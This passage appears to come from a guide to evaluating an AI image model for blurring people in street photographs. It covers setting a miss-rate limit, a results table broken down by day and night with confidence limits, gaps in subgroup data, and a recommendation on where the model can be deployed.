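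The assessor then lists the possible failures and judges how serious each is. The model could miss a person, misplace the mask or mark a statue. A blurred statue does little harm, but a missed person outside a women's refuge could be in danger, and removing the photograph later may not undo the harm. Before seeing any results, the company decides that the model may miss at most 0.5% of people. It applies this limit separately to day and night photographs, and plans separate counts for children, wheelchair users and people with different skin tones.

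The next step is elicitation. The assessor tries different prompts, and light tuning if the provider allows it, on photographs set aside for this purpose. The assessor also tests a specialised segmentation model in the same way, since it may be cheaper and more accurate. To test for the misuse, the assessor makes a serious attempt to get the generator to find one person across many photographs. The failure of a few simple prompts does not rule out the ability.

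For the main test, the assessor draws a random sample of the company's newest photographs, which can't be in the model's training data, and has people mark everyone in them. The generator gets one attempt at each photograph, as it would in use. Suppose the results are as follows, with upper limits at 95% confidence:

| Photographs | People | Missed | Measured rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
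| Day | 2,850 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Night | 150 | 3 | 2.0% | 5% |
| All | 3,000 | 6 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The overall result meets the company's limit, but the night result does not. The confidence limits assume that misses are independent, but people in the same photograph share its lighting and camera, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. If the sample contains 150 wheelchair users and the generator misses none of them, its miss rate for wheelchair users could still be as high as 2%. The company would need more photographs of them before it could claim to meet its limit for that group.

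A random sample contains few examples of rare conditions, so the assessor adds separate tests with snow, carnival costumes and a new camera. These results show where the model fails, but they should not be included in the overall rate, because such photographs are more common in the tests than in use.

The assessor also has to find out who could correct a miss. The company could run a second model, but the two may miss the same people. Six misses are too few to measure how often that happens, so the company needs a larger collection of difficult photographs. Residents can report a photograph in which they are recognisable, but only after publication.

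On this evidence, the company could use the generator for day photographs, with further checks for groups on which the company has too little data, and have employees mark people in night photographs. It should block searches for individuals, or assess them as a separate use with far more serious consequences. The forecast for day photographs is at most about 3,000 missed people in every million. The company can check this every month against a new random sample. If the provider replaces the model, the company has to repeat the tests, even if the new version scores higher on public benchmarks.
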